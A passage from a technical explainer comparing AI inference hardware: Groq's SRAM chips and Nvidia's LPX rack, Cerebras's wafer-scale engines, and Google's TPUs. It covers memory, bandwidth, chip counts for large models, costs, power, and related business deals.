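Each of Groq's chips was cheap to make. GlobalFoundries produced them with an old 14-nanometer process, and Patel and Nishball estimated that a wafer cost less than $6,000, compared with about $16,000 for an H100 wafer. Nvidia also paid about $1,150 for the HBM on each H100, plus the cost of advanced packaging. Groq needed neither, so shortages of HBM and packaging didn't limit its production.

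But Groq needed hundreds of times as many chips. Patel and Nishball estimated that its silicon cost less per token than Nvidia's when both companies set up their systems for fast answers. When both set them up for the most total output, Nvidia's hardware produced about ten times as much per dollar. A GPU has enough memory for many users' KV caches, while Groq's chips had much less room for them.

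Groq claimed that its chips ran Llama 2 at a tenth of the cost of GPUs. The Next Platform pointed out that this could not apply to the price of the machine. An eight-GPU server cost more than $400,000, so a system of 576 Groq chips would have had to cost about $40,000, or $69 per chip, including each chip's share of the servers and network.

The cost objection therefore depends on how much customers will pay for speed. In early 2024, companies that sold access to models saw no market for fast answers at ten times the price. Patel and Nishball expected that to change once AI agents, which wait for one model response after another, became common.

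### Nvidia licenses the design and hires the engineers

On December 24, 2025, Nvidia made a deal with Groq that the press valued at $20 billion. The deal is legally a license to use Groq's technology, and Groq announced it as non-exclusive. Groq also said that Ross, president Sunny Madra and other employees would join Nvidia, and that Groq would stay independent under a new chief executive and keep running GroqCloud, its service for renting access to models.

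In Nvidia's accounts, the deal looks more like the purchase of a company. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), the annual report lists $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year. Nvidia booked $14.4 billion of this as goodwill, the amount by which the price of a business exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. Nvidia's quarterly report (2026) shows $3.96 billion still unpaid in April, listed as "accrued purchase consideration". The remaining $3 billion of the headline figure may be pay for the employees who moved, which accounting rules usually keep separate from the purchase price.

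Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two Democratic senators, wrote to Nvidia that it had acquired Groq "in all but name" and seemed to have structured the deal to avoid an antitrust review. They argued that a license is worth less to other companies now that the key engineers work for Nvidia. They also cited a news report that the deal ended talks about OpenAI using Groq's chips. Another company can still license the design in principle, but the current version comes from Nvidia, which already dominates the GPU market.

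### The LPX rack

Nvidia presented its first Groq product on March 16, 2026, less than three months after the deal, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts the Groq 3 language processing unit* (2026) reported. The chip is called the LP30, and a rack of 256 is called the Groq 3 LPX. In August, Nvidia announced that the rack was in full production.

| | First Groq chip | LP30 |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM per chip | 230 MB | 500 MB |
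| SRAM bandwidth per chip | up to 80 TB/s | 150 TB/s |
| Chips per rack | 72 | 256 |
| SRAM per rack | 17 GB | 128 GB |

So one LPX rack has about as much SRAM as the eight racks of 2024. Most of the improvement comes from fitting 3.6 times as many chips in a rack, since each chip has only 2.2 times as much memory. At 500 megabytes per chip, the weights of Llama 2 70B alone need 140 chips, whereas The Next Platform had expected the next generation to run the model on about 100.

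The rack's combined SRAM bandwidth is about 40 petabytes per second, roughly 25 times the HBM bandwidth of a Vera Rubin rack, but the Vera Rubin rack has about 160 times as much memory.

The LP30 keeps Groq's advance scheduling, which Nvidia says helps with tensor parallelism. For a single user, the partial results that the chips exchange are so small that starting a transfer can take longer than sending the data. With a fixed schedule, a chip can send each 320-byte piece as soon as it is ready, while calculating the next one. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives a chip-to-chip delay of 350 nanoseconds. If each exchange takes one hop, Kimi K3's roughly 190 exchanges per token would add only about 0.07 milliseconds.

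### Why the other 12 terabytes don't solve the problem

Nvidia also advertises 12 terabytes of DDR5, a type of ordinary DRAM, in each LPX rack. Each of the rack's 32 trays has eight LP30s. According to Nvidia's technical description, a tray has up to 256 gigabytes of DRAM behind an expansion chip and 128 gigabytes on its host processor. The rack's 12 terabytes would be enough to store a model with 2 trillion weights six times over.

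However, the chips can't read weights from DRAM nearly as fast as from SRAM. If the DRAM in each tray delivers 500 gigabytes per second, a plausible figure for one server processor, the whole rack can read 16 terabytes per second from DRAM. That is about 1/2,500 of the SRAM bandwidth, and less than a single Rubin GPU can read from its HBM.

At this rate, refilling the rack's SRAM would take about 8 milliseconds. That is fast enough to switch to another model or reload a returning user's KV cache. But a machine that generates 1,000 tokens per second has only one millisecond for each token, so an operator who leaves much of a model in DRAM loses most of the speed that justifies buying the rack.

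### Sixteen racks for two trillion weights

A model with 2 trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes at 8 bits. Holding it entirely in SRAM takes 16 LPX racks of 128 gigabytes each, or 4,096 chips in total. That would leave only 48 gigabytes for all users' KV caches and intermediate results, so a practical installation would need more racks. The same weights at the same precision fit on one server with eight B300s.

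Storing the weights at 4 bits would almost halve the number of racks, but ServeTheHome reports that the LP30 supports formats only down to 8 bits. Nvidia plans to add its own 4-bit format in the LP35, due in 2027. That format stores an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 weights, so the 2-trillion-weight model would take about 1,125 gigabytes, or nine racks if the SRAM per rack stays the same.

It is also unclear how well the design works at this size. Tom's Hardware reports that it can scale past 1,000 chips, which is about four racks. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* reports that an analyst at the launch asked how many chips a trillion-weight model would need, and suggested that the rack might be meant for models of around 70 billion weights. For the largest models, Nvidia plans to combine LPX with Rubin GPUs so that the SRAM doesn't have to hold everything.

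### The test with Gemma 4 31B

The first independent speed test used a much smaller model. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and services, ran Google's Gemma 4 31B on LPX and measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context. With 10,000 tokens of context, the speed was almost the same, at 3,382. The next-fastest public service reached 870 tokens per second.

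The comparison somewhat favors LPX. Tom's Hardware notes that Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests, one at a time, to a private service, while the competing services were also handling other customers. Still, GPUs could not easily match the result. Gemma 4 31B uses all its weights for every token, so eight B200s running it at 8 bits would be limited to about 2,000 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

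In its account of the test, Nvidia doesn't say how many chips were used. The weights need at least 62 LP30s at 8 bits, or 124 at 16 bits, and the whole model fits in one rack of 256. The real number was probably well above the minimum, because Nvidia attributes the speed to splitting layers among many chips. In its own demonstration, Nvidia reached 10,996 tokens per second with the same model. If LP30s read 31 gigabytes of weights one chip at a time, they could not exceed about 4,800 tokens per second, so either many chips were reading at once or speculative decoding made up the difference.

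The test is more informative about speed than about size. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, only about 3.4 times as many as Gemma, so a model like it could plausibly produce output very fast if all its weights are in SRAM. But K3 has 90 times as many weights in total, and the test didn't involve the network between racks or the changing choice of experts. It also doesn't show how speed and cost change with many users. Nvidia's published result for a 2-trillion-weight model on LPX and Rubin together is a projection.

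### Who pays for the speed

Anthropic charges six times as much for its fast mode, which shows that the market for fast answers Patel and Nishball were waiting for now exists. Nvidia points to coding agents, which run at about 60 tokens per second in the most popular tools. A 5,000-token response takes 83 seconds at that speed and 1.5 seconds at the speed of the Gemma test. An agent may need hundreds of responses to finish a task.

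In its sales material, Nvidia assumes its customers could charge very high prices for such speed. It projects revenue from a 2-trillion-weight model at $6 per million tokens in an ordinary tier, and at $45 and $150 in two fast tiers that also offer longer context. These prices are a seller's assumptions and apply to LPX racks working with GPUs, so they don't show that 16 LPX racks alone would pay for themselves.

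Amsterdam-based Nebius is the first cloud company to adopt LPX. It will offer the hardware through Token Factory, its service for running open models. In StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*, Nebius's technology chief Danila Shtan says developers will reach it through the interface they already use. They will pay by the token, and the racks will stay in Nebius's data centers. Nvidia's August announcement also named CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, but for network equipment and ordinary processors, not for LPX.

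## Cerebras's wafer-sized chips: dozens of very large devices

Cerebras Systems, of Sunnyvale, California, puts as much SRAM as possible on one enormous chip, whereas Groq spreads it over hundreds of small ones. Chipmakers normally print many copies of a chip on a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimeters across, and then cut the disc up. Cerebras keeps the wafer in one piece and uses most of it as a single processor, the Wafer-Scale Engine. The third version, the WSE-3, has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, as much as 88 of Nvidia's LP30s. A model with trillions of weights therefore takes dozens of wafers instead of thousands of small chips.

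### How a wafer becomes one processor

A lithography machine prints a wafer one rectangle at a time, with the same pattern in each. Xie and colleagues explain that Cerebras prints 84 of these rectangles, called fields, in a 12 by 7 grid. An ordinary wafer has empty strips between the fields, where a saw later separates the chips. Cerebras runs wires across these strips to connect the circuits in neighboring fields, so the whole grid forms one network. The finished chip is a square 21.5 centimeters on each side. Each field covers about 550 square millimeters and has about half a gigabyte of SRAM, roughly as much as one LP30.

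Every wafer has defects, and a single defect can ruin an ordinary chip. Among processors close to the maximum printable size, typically well under half work as they come off the production line. Cerebras would almost never get 84 flawless fields on the same wafer, so it designed the chip to work despite defects. Each core is only about 0.05 square millimeters, so a defect usually disables just one. Cerebras switches on 900,000 of the roughly 970,000 cores on each wafer.

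The wiring also has to go around the dead cores. Cerebras orders a special set of masks for the upper wiring layers of each batch of wafers, because wafers within a batch are more alike than wafers from different batches. The extra masks add a lot to the cost, but nearly every wafer ends up in a working machine.

SRAM takes up half of the chip's area but holds only 44 gigabytes, slightly more than the 36 gigabytes in one stack of HBM. A B300 GPU has eight of these stacks, which give it 6.5 times as much memory as the wafer. The wafer's advantage is bandwidth, since its cores read from the SRAM beside them at a combined 21 petabytes per second, about 2,600 times the rate at which a B300 reads its HBM.

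The wafer's computing power is much less unusual. Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) at 16-bit precision, but this figure assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight multiplications because they involve a zero. Without that assumption, Xie and colleagues get 15.6 petaflops, about as much as one B300 delivers at 4 bits.

The wafer's balance point is 0.74 operations per byte, compared with more than a thousand for the newest GPUs. Decode for one user performs two operations per byte, so in theory it could keep all of the wafer's arithmetic circuits busy. The wafer has no such advantage in prefill.

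### Why the links to other wafers are slow

Data leaves a WSE-3 over 12 Ethernet connections of 100 gigabits per second, or 150 gigabytes per second in total. An Nvidia Blackwell GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink. The LP30, a far smaller chip than the wafer, has eight times as much link bandwidth.

This is because the wafer's fields are identical. Each fast link needs its own circuit of 1 to 3 square millimeters, which is useful only near the wafer's edge, where signals can get out. Cerebras can't put these circuits in the edge fields alone, because the wires between fields line up only if every field has the same layout. The factory could in principle swap masks partway through a wafer, but Xie and colleagues consider the risk to production too great.

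Cerebras therefore has to add any new link circuit to all 84 fields. Fifty fields in the 12-by-7 grid have neighbors on every side, so about 60 percent of the new circuits would be stranded inside the wafer. They would take space from cores and memory, and data crossing the wafer would have to go around them. Cerebras is working on sending data upward instead, by bonding a second wafer with optical links onto the first. This is difficult because optical parts are sensitive to temperature and the processor runs hot.

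Refilling a wafer's SRAM at 150 gigabytes per second takes about 0.3 seconds, which is far too long to bring in weights from outside for each token. Each system's accompanying server, which has 6 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, can therefore store KV caches but can't replace SRAM for the weights.

### Why each wafer gets its own layers

The slow links also determine how Cerebras divides a model. With tensor parallelism, Kimi K3's roughly 190 exchanges per token would cross from wafer to wafer. A message between two WSE-3s takes about 5 microseconds, so the exchanges would take almost a millisecond per token, not counting the time to transfer the data.

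Expert parallelism has a similar problem. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) concludes that pipeline parallelism is the only workable choice. Each wafer gets complete layers, including all their experts, so the heavy traffic among experts stays on the wafer.

Cerebras has run Llama 3 70B on four wafers in this way. This suggests it stored the weights at 16 bits, since at 8 bits they would fit on two wafers. The 16-bit weights take up 140 gigabytes, so each wafer would hold 20 of the model's 80 layers, about 35 gigabytes, and have 9 gigabytes left. Groq used 576 of its first-generation chips for Llama 2 70B, a model of the same size, and those chips had less SRAM in total than the four wafers.

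Going by the model's published dimensions, its KV cache takes about 330 kilobytes per token at 16 bits. The 36 gigabytes left over on the four wafers would therefore hold about 110,000 tokens for all users together, not much more than the median coding request of 96,000. Keeping all four wafers busy takes at least four requests at once, which would leave fewer than 30,000 tokens for each request.

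### Kimi K3 on 59 wafers

In October 2026, Chieng used Kimi K3 to show how Cerebras places a much larger model. Chieng rounds the model up to 3 trillion weights, which take up 1,500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, or about 16 gigabytes for each of the 93 layers. (The released files are slightly larger, at just under 17 gigabytes per layer.) Two layers fit on a 44-gigabyte wafer, but three would need 48 gigabytes.

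Chieng puts the 69 layers that have a small, fixed-size cache on wafers in pairs, which takes 35 wafers. The other 24 layers have caches that grow with the text, so each gets its own wafer, with the remaining 28 gigabytes used for the cache. The total is 59 wafers.

At 44 gigabytes per wafer, 1,500 gigabytes of weights would need only 35 wafers. Keeping every layer whole raises the count to 47, and reserving space for the cache raises it to 59. The 59 wafers have 2.6 terabytes of SRAM in total, and the weights use less than 60 percent of it.

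The 28 gigabytes on each of the 24 cache wafers limit how many requests can be in progress at once. Chieng assumes an average request of 256,000 tokens and an 8-bit cache. LMSYS gives a figure of 27 kilobytes per token, apparently for 16-bit storage. Halving that for 8 bits and dividing it among the 24 layers gives a little under 0.6 kilobytes per token for each layer. A 256,000-token request then takes up about 145 megabytes on each cache wafer, so roughly 190 fit at once. With requests of 100,000 tokens, the limit would be about 500.

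A real installation would handle somewhat fewer requests, since the software and intermediate results also need memory. The wafers with two layers are not the bottleneck, because by LMSYS's figures their 12 spare gigabytes would hold the fixed data of more than 900 requests.

With a single request, only one of the 59 wafers would be working at any moment. Cerebras therefore keeps many requests in the pipeline so that each wafer works on a different one. A wafer can also process a small group of requests, called a micro-batch, together. The number of requests in progress is roughly the number of stages times the micro-batch size.

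With 59 stages and room for 190 long requests, each group could contain about three requests. In practice, Cerebras divides the work into many more stages than Chieng's example does, so the groups would be smaller.

Chieng gives a speed of 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second for models of this kind on the faster wafers that Cerebras introduced in 2026. Memory bandwidth hardly limits this speed, so the formula that works reasonably well for GPUs is of little use here. At those wafers' 43 petabytes per second, reading the 135 gigabytes that Kimi K3 uses per token would take about 3 microseconds. The hops between wafers, at 2 microseconds each, take about 120 microseconds in total. Together, these delays would still allow more than 8,000 tokens per second, so most of the time must go to other work on each wafer, probably including moving data between cores.

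### Why DeepSeek V4 Pro needs 20 systems or 40

Xie, Shan and Chu estimate that running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, with its full context of a million tokens takes at least about 20 Cerebras systems, each with one wafer. Handling 256 requests at once takes about 40 systems, which would cost more than $20 million and draw 1 megawatt.

These numbers are much lower than Chieng's 59, partly because the model is smaller. At 4 bits, V4 Pro's weights take up about 800 gigabytes, just over half as much as Kimi K3's. Each wafer holds 44 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 19 wafers, and 20 systems have little room for anything else.

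Chieng's 59-wafer layout for Kimi K3 includes space for about 190 long requests, so it is more comparable to the 40-system estimate. The layout needs about 20 wafers per trillion weights, while the estimate needs 25. The estimate's larger number of requests explains most of the remaining difference, because both leave around 3.5 gigabytes of cache per request.

The cost estimate works out to about $500,000 per system. Building one costs Cerebras an estimated $450,000, so the sale price would probably be higher. In May, Xie and colleagues compared a wafer with about $1 million worth of GPUs or Groq chips. At $1 million each, 40 systems would cost $40 million, and the 59 wafers for Kimi K3 would cost $59 million.

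### Power and cooling

Cerebras builds each WSE-3 into a machine called the CS-3, which takes up about a third of a rack. It also sells racks with two of them. Estimates of the CS-3's power draw range from 23 to 27 kilowatts, nearly as much as two eight-GPU servers. Almost all of that power goes into the wafer, which runs at about 1 volt, so 25 kilowatts requires around 25,000 amperes. Cerebras supplies this current through 84 power converters behind the wafer, one for each field.

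Silicon and circuit boards expand by different amounts as they heat up. Across the wafer's 21.5-centimeter width, the difference is large enough to crack a conventional chip package. Cerebras therefore presses the wafer against a polished copper plate so that the two can slide past each other while staying in contact. Coolant runs through fine channels in the back of the plate. Cerebras could not use fans because the type of heat spreader in air-cooled GPU servers would dry out at the wafer's size.

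One CS-3 needs about 100 liters of coolant per minute, almost half as much as a GB200 rack, which draws over five times as much power. The CS-3 also needs colder coolant, at about 21°C when it enters, while Nvidia's racks accept up to 45°C. Cerebras's chiller plant in Oklahoma City can remove about 21 megawatts of heat. It produces water at 5°C, which a heat exchanger then warms to the right temperature.

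At 25 kilowatts per wafer, the 59 wafers for Kimi K3 would draw about 1.5 megawatts and need almost 6,000 liters of coolant per minute. A model of that size needs a data center with chillers, but a good machine room could house one CS-3, which is enough for a small model.

### What the CS-4 changes

In August 2026, Cerebras announced the CS-4, a rack with three wafers. The wafers, called WSE-3 Turbo, have the same design as before but run at twice the clock speed. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) lists most of the specifications below. The CS-4 power figures are calculated from Xie, Shan and Chu's estimate of 125 to 135 kilowatts per rack.

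| | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per rack | 2 | 3 |
| SRAM per wafer | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth per wafer | 21 PB/s | 43 PB/s |
| Link bandwidth per wafer | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| Delay between wafers | 5 microseconds | 2 microseconds with direct links |
| Power per wafer | 23 to 27 kW | 42 to 45 kW |

Each wafer has the same amount of SRAM as before, so a large model needs just as many wafers. Kimi K3's 59 wafers would fill 20 CS-4 racks and draw 2.5 to 2.7 megawatts. The extra power makes the system faster, and Xie and colleagues say each wafer costs about the same to manufacture. They also expect the CS-4 to need much less coolant per kilowatt, which would let Cerebras use more standard cooling equipment.

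The CS-4 offers at best slightly better performance per watt than the CS-3, because speed and power both roughly double. On its CS-4 product page, *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, Cerebras claims up to ten times the CS-3's output per watt. The company may be comparing the two systems at a speed close to the CS-3's limit, where the CS-3 can serve very few users.

That page also claims more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 50 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, 50 trillion weights would take up 25 terabytes and need at least 569 wafers. At 2 microseconds per hop, a token would spend more than 1.1 milliseconds moving between wafers, which limits the speed to under 900 tokens per second even before counting the time spent computing. To reach 1,000, Cerebras would need speculative decoding or some other way to get more than one token from each pass. The machine would also fill 190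 racks and draw about 25 megawatts.

Wafers with more memory will take longer to arrive. At the Hot Chips conference in August, Cerebras said the CS-5 would follow in 2027 and generate up to 10,000 tokens per second for one user. According to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the later CS-6 will have DRAM stacked on top of the wafer. That could substantially reduce the number of wafers each model needs, but Cerebras has given few details.

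### Are wafers too expensive for large models?

In May 2026, Xie and colleagues argued that Cerebras could hardly serve large models economically, or even medium-sized ones with long contexts. They calculated at the time that DeepSeek V4 needed 24 CS-3s. For the same price, a customer could buy five GB300 racks, which would have about 100 terabytes of memory in total, compared with about 1 terabyte on the wafers, enough for far more users and longer texts.

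The models on Cerebras's public service supported this view. The largest in full production had 120 billion weights, and the largest in preview had 355 billion. Cerebras had withdrawn Llama 70B and 405B and had never publicly offered DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2, two of the most popular open models of 2025. It also limited requests to 128,000 tokens, while almost half of the coding requests that Xie and colleagues had recorded were longer. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which OpenAI had released on Cerebras hardware in February, ran at up to 2,000 tokens per second, but it was a small model that OpenAI had trained on the outputs of a much larger one.

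Cerebras put a larger model, the trillion-weight Kimi K2.6, into production that same month, at 981 tokens per second according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model*. Cerebras stores the weights at their original 4 bits and does the arithmetic at 16 bits. This saves SRAM, which matters more on a wafer than saving arithmetic.

In August, OpenAI introduced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, at the time its most capable model, on CS-3s. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a top speed of 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times that of the standard service. Cerebras (2026) says the model has the same weights, precision and context settings as on GPUs, and each wafer holds different layers, as in the Kimi K3 example. In the company's tests on professional tasks, the work finished 5.6 times faster. This is less than the gain in token speed, presumably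 because an agent also spends time running programs and waiting for other systems.

Wafers can run a frontier model, but how cheaply is less clear. OpenAI opened the service only to selected customers and said it would expand access as capacity grew. Xie, Shan and Chu expected OpenAI to limit requests to 256,000 tokens instead of a million to save space for the KV cache. That limit would be hard to reconcile with Cerebras's statement about identical context settings. In May, Xie and colleagues predicted that models with over a trillion weights and million-token contexts would run below 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras. OpenAI has not published Sol's size, but the model's speed of 750 tokens per second fits that prediction.

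Newer models also weaken the objection because their KV caches are much smaller. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as Llama 3 70B but needs about a twelfth as much cache per token at the same precision. Xie and colleagues made a similar point about DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its weights need about as many wafers as the weights of Llama 405B, which Cerebras had already served, but its cache is far smaller. They concluded that large models might become attractive on wafers if enough people use them at once.

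Smaller caches do not reduce the number of wafers needed to hold the weights, so a model with 1.6 trillion weights still needs about 20 wafers to run at all. That minimum is easier to justify for a company with many customers who pay extra for speed than for a group that wants one working copy of the model.

Cerebras's accounts give some indication of what customers will pay. For the second quarter of 2026, Cerebras (2026) reported a gross margin of 14 percent under standard accounting rules and 41 percent by its own adjusted measure, which leaves out items such as stock compensation and the cost of share options for customers. Both margins are positive, so customers paid more than it cost to supply them, but the company was losing money overall.

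### OpenAI's 750 megawatts

OpenAI is by far the most important of these customers. In December 2025, it agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, and it announced the deal in January (OpenAI, 2026). The capacity arrives in stages through 2028, each with a term of three to four years. Press reports first valued the deal at more than $10 billion, but Cerebras disclosed a value of over $20 billion when it filed to go public in April (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI can add another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030.

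Cerebras hosts the machines, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). OpenAI therefore buys the use of hardware in data centers it does not run, and it reimburses Cerebras for costs such as rent, electricity and security.

OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6 percent interest, which it waives on any part that Cerebras repays in computing capacity. In addition, OpenAI received the right to buy 33.4 million Cerebras shares for almost nothing, most of which become available as Cerebras delivers the promised capacity. Xie and colleagues calculate that OpenAI could own as much as 12 percent of the company. They value the shares at up to $2.7 billion, about a tenth of the revenue expected from OpenAI, so the shares work much like a discount.

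At the end of 2025, Cerebras had $24.6 billion in contracted future revenue, nearly all of it from OpenAI. By the end of September 2026, the total had grown only to $26 billion, although Cerebras had since signed Amazon and Oracle. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reports that Microsoft also signed a deal later, with the first revenue due in early 2027, and notes concerns that these newer deals are small.

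Cerebras has some advantages in building so much capacity, because its wafers don't need HBM, advanced packaging or 3-nanometer production, all of which are in short supply. Finding buildings with enough power and cooling may be harder. In August, Cerebras had more than 600 megawatts of data center capacity running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027, and it needs some of that for other customers.

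If each CS-3 draws 25 kilowatts, 750 megawatts could power about 30,000 of them, ignoring the electricity for cooling. That would be enough for about 500 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 in Chieng's layout.

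## Google's TPUs: ordinary-sized chips in very large groups

Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) keep a model's weights in HBM, as GPUs do, so a model needs about as many TPUs as GPUs if each chip has the same amount of memory. TPUs differ from GPUs mainly in their network. Google links thousands of TPUs into one installation, called a pod, and gives each model only as many chips as it needs.

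Google designed the first TPUs more than a decade ago for its own voice recognition and translation. It now trains and runs its Gemini models on them and rents them out through Google Cloud. Since 2026, it has also sold some to other companies.

### Matrix units, built-in links and optical switches

A TPU does most of its arithmetic in a few large matrix units, while a large GPU spreads its arithmetic over more than a hundred cores. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes the fourth-generation chip, which has eight matrix units, each a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers. Numbers flow through the grid from one multiplier to the next, so the chip reads each number from memory once and uses it many times. This design saves energy and needs less control circuitry, but it works best when the matrices are large and regular.

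Each TPU also has built-in network links. In a TPU v4 pod, every chip connects directly to six neighbors, and data for a more distant chip passes through the chips in between. A rack holds 64 chips, wired with copper cables into a 4 by 4 by 4 cube. Further links join opposite faces of the cube, so a message leaving one side comes back in on the other, an arrangement called a 3D torus.

Optical switches connect the racks, using tiny mirrors to steer light from one fiber into another. The mirrors take milliseconds to move, far too long to direct individual messages, so they set up connections that stay in place for a whole job. In TPU v4, 48 switches join 64 racks into a pod of 4,096 chips. The optical equipment accounts for less than 5 percent of the pod's cost and less than 3 percent of its power.

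Google can move the mirrors to join any free racks into a slice, which works as a single machine. In the previous generation, a job that needed 256 chips had to wait for 256 idle chips next to one another. The switches let it use any four free racks and let the system leave out a rack that has failed. Several customers can also share a pod, because the switches leave no network connection between their slices.

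A pod is far too big for one copy of a model, so each copy runs on a slice. A full pod of Ironwood, the newest TPU generally available to rent, has more than 1,100 times as much memory as Kimi K3's weights take up. If one copy of the model used all 9,216 chips, each chip would have very little to calculate and spend most of its time exchanging results. Running many copies on separate slices produces far more text. Small slices were already common in November 2022, when Jouppi and colleagues sampled one day's use of TPU v4. Of the slices in use, 29 percent had fewer than 64 chips and another 14 percent had exactly 64.

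### PaLM on 64 chips

*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how Google split its language model PaLM across 64 TPU v4 chips. PaLM has 540 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. Each chip had 32 gigabytes of HBM, for a total of about 2 terabytes. At 8 bits, the weights would have fit on 17 chips, so most of the 64 were there for speed and to hold the KV cache.

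Pope and colleagues used a form of tensor parallelism suited to the torus. They cut each weight matrix in both directions, so with 64 chips, a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096 weights becomes 64 squares of 256 by 256. Each chip keeps one square and exchanges results only with the chips in the same row or column. Communication time falls with the square root of the number of chips, so using four times as many chips halves it. The simplest way to split a layer is to cut each matrix into strips, one per chip, but every chip then has to exchange the full set of intermediate results, however many chips there are, so communication soon takes up most of the time.

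The KV cache needed a different method. PaLM's design keeps the cache small by sharing one set of stored values across all parts of an attention layer. Splitting the layer in the usual way would have put a full copy of the cache on every chip, a problem LMSYS later had with Kimi K3 on GPUs. Pope and colleagues instead gave each chip the caches of different requests. With 512 requests at once, this raised the longest possible context from 165 tokens to 10,700.

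With 8-bit weights and 64 requests at once, the system took 28.5 milliseconds per token, so each user got about 35 tokens per second. With 16-bit weights, it took 36.9 milliseconds. The 64 chips could read 77 terabytes per second from HBM, enough to read all the 8-bit weights in 7 milliseconds, so the system ran at about a quarter of the speed its memory bandwidth would theoretically allow. When set up to maximize total output, with 512 requests and 16-bit weights, it produced about 5,500 tokens per second, but only 11 per user.

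Pope and colleagues also compared their results with published figures for Nvidia's own serving software on a model of similar size. Nvidia's software used at most 46 percent of the available computing power when the model was split across 16 A100 GPUs, and at most 33 percent across 32, probably because of communication between the GPUs. Google's system gave the fastest answers in the comparison but used at least twice as many chips.

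### What one chip holds now

Memory per chip has grown ninefold since TPU v4:

| | TPU v4 | Ironwood | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |
| HBM per chip | 32 GB | 192 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth per chip | 1.2 TB/s | 7.4 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| Largest pod | 4,096 chips | 9,216 chips | 1,152 chips |
| HBM in that pod | 131 TB | 1,770 TB | 332 TB |

PaLM's weights at 8 bits would now fit on two TPU 8i chips. Google also offers Ironwood in a smaller pod of 256 chips, with about 49 terabytes of memory.

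The eighth generation is the first in which Google designed separate chips for training and for running models. The TPU 8t, for training, has more computing power, while the 8i has more memory. *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (ServeTheHome, 2026) lists six stacks of HBM for the 8t and eight for the 8i. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that only 1,024 of the 1,152 chips in an 8i pod are active at once. Together, the active chips have about 295 terabytes of memory, almost 15 times as much as a GB300 rack.

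Kimi K3's weights would fit in the memory of six TPU 8i chips, but the chips come in trays of four, so the smallest convenient slice would be two trays, or eight chips. Eight 8i chips have 2.3 terabytes of memory, the same as a server with eight B300 GPUs. Their bandwidth is slightly higher, which would allow about 510 tokens per second for one user, compared with 470 on the B300 server. Eight Ironwood chips have 1,536 gigabytes, slightly too little for K3. If Ironwood slices come in the same sizes as TPU v4 slices, the next size up has 16 chips.

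These are minimums for storage, and a practical slice may have to be larger. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, lists vLLM and SGLang among the programs that can serve models on TPUs, but it doesn't give a slice size for any open model. On the same page, Google claims that the 8i has 80 percent better performance per dollar than earlier TPUs when producing fast answers from large mixture-of-experts models, the work it designed the chip for.

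In April 2026, Vahdat promised in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the 8i would be generally available by the end of the year. In mid-November, the product page still listed it as "coming soon", along with the 8t and two versions that Google had just announced. One of these, the 8i Max, puts two 8i chips in one package and has twice the computing power, SRAM and HBM bandwidth of the 8i. Dotson (2026) reports in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* that it also has twice the HBM capacity. That would be 576 gigabytes, so three packages could hold K3. But Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* lists the memory capacity as not stated, and notes that Google has given no prices or shipping dates.

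### Shorter paths for mixture-of-experts models

The torus suits training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbors, but it works less well for mixture-of-experts models, because any chip may have to send data to any other. Jouppi and colleagues describe an early remedy that uses the optical switches to connect some racks in a slightly twisted pattern. On a slice of 128 chips, this let all the chips exchange data with one another 63 percent faster.

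For the 8i, Google replaced the torus with a network called Boardfly. Four chips form a tray, and eight trays, each directly linked to every other, form a group of 32 chips. Optical switches then connect up to 36 groups, also with direct links between them. Gupta and Mugazambi compare the longest paths in a system of 1,024 chips. In an 8 by 8 by 16 torus, a message may have to go halfway around a ring in each dimension, which takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. With Boardfly, a message takes at most seven hops.

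The number of hops matters most in decode, because the messages are small and each layer has to wait for the slowest expert's result. If each hop took half a microsecond, a 16-hop path would take 8 microseconds, and Kimi K3's roughly 185 trips per token to and from its experts could take 1.5 milliseconds in total. That alone would limit a user to fewer than 700 tokens per second. With seven hops, the trips would take about 0.65 milliseconds. In practice, many experts would be closer, so the delay would be shorter with either network. Google claims that Boardfly reduces this delay by up to half for communication-heavy work.

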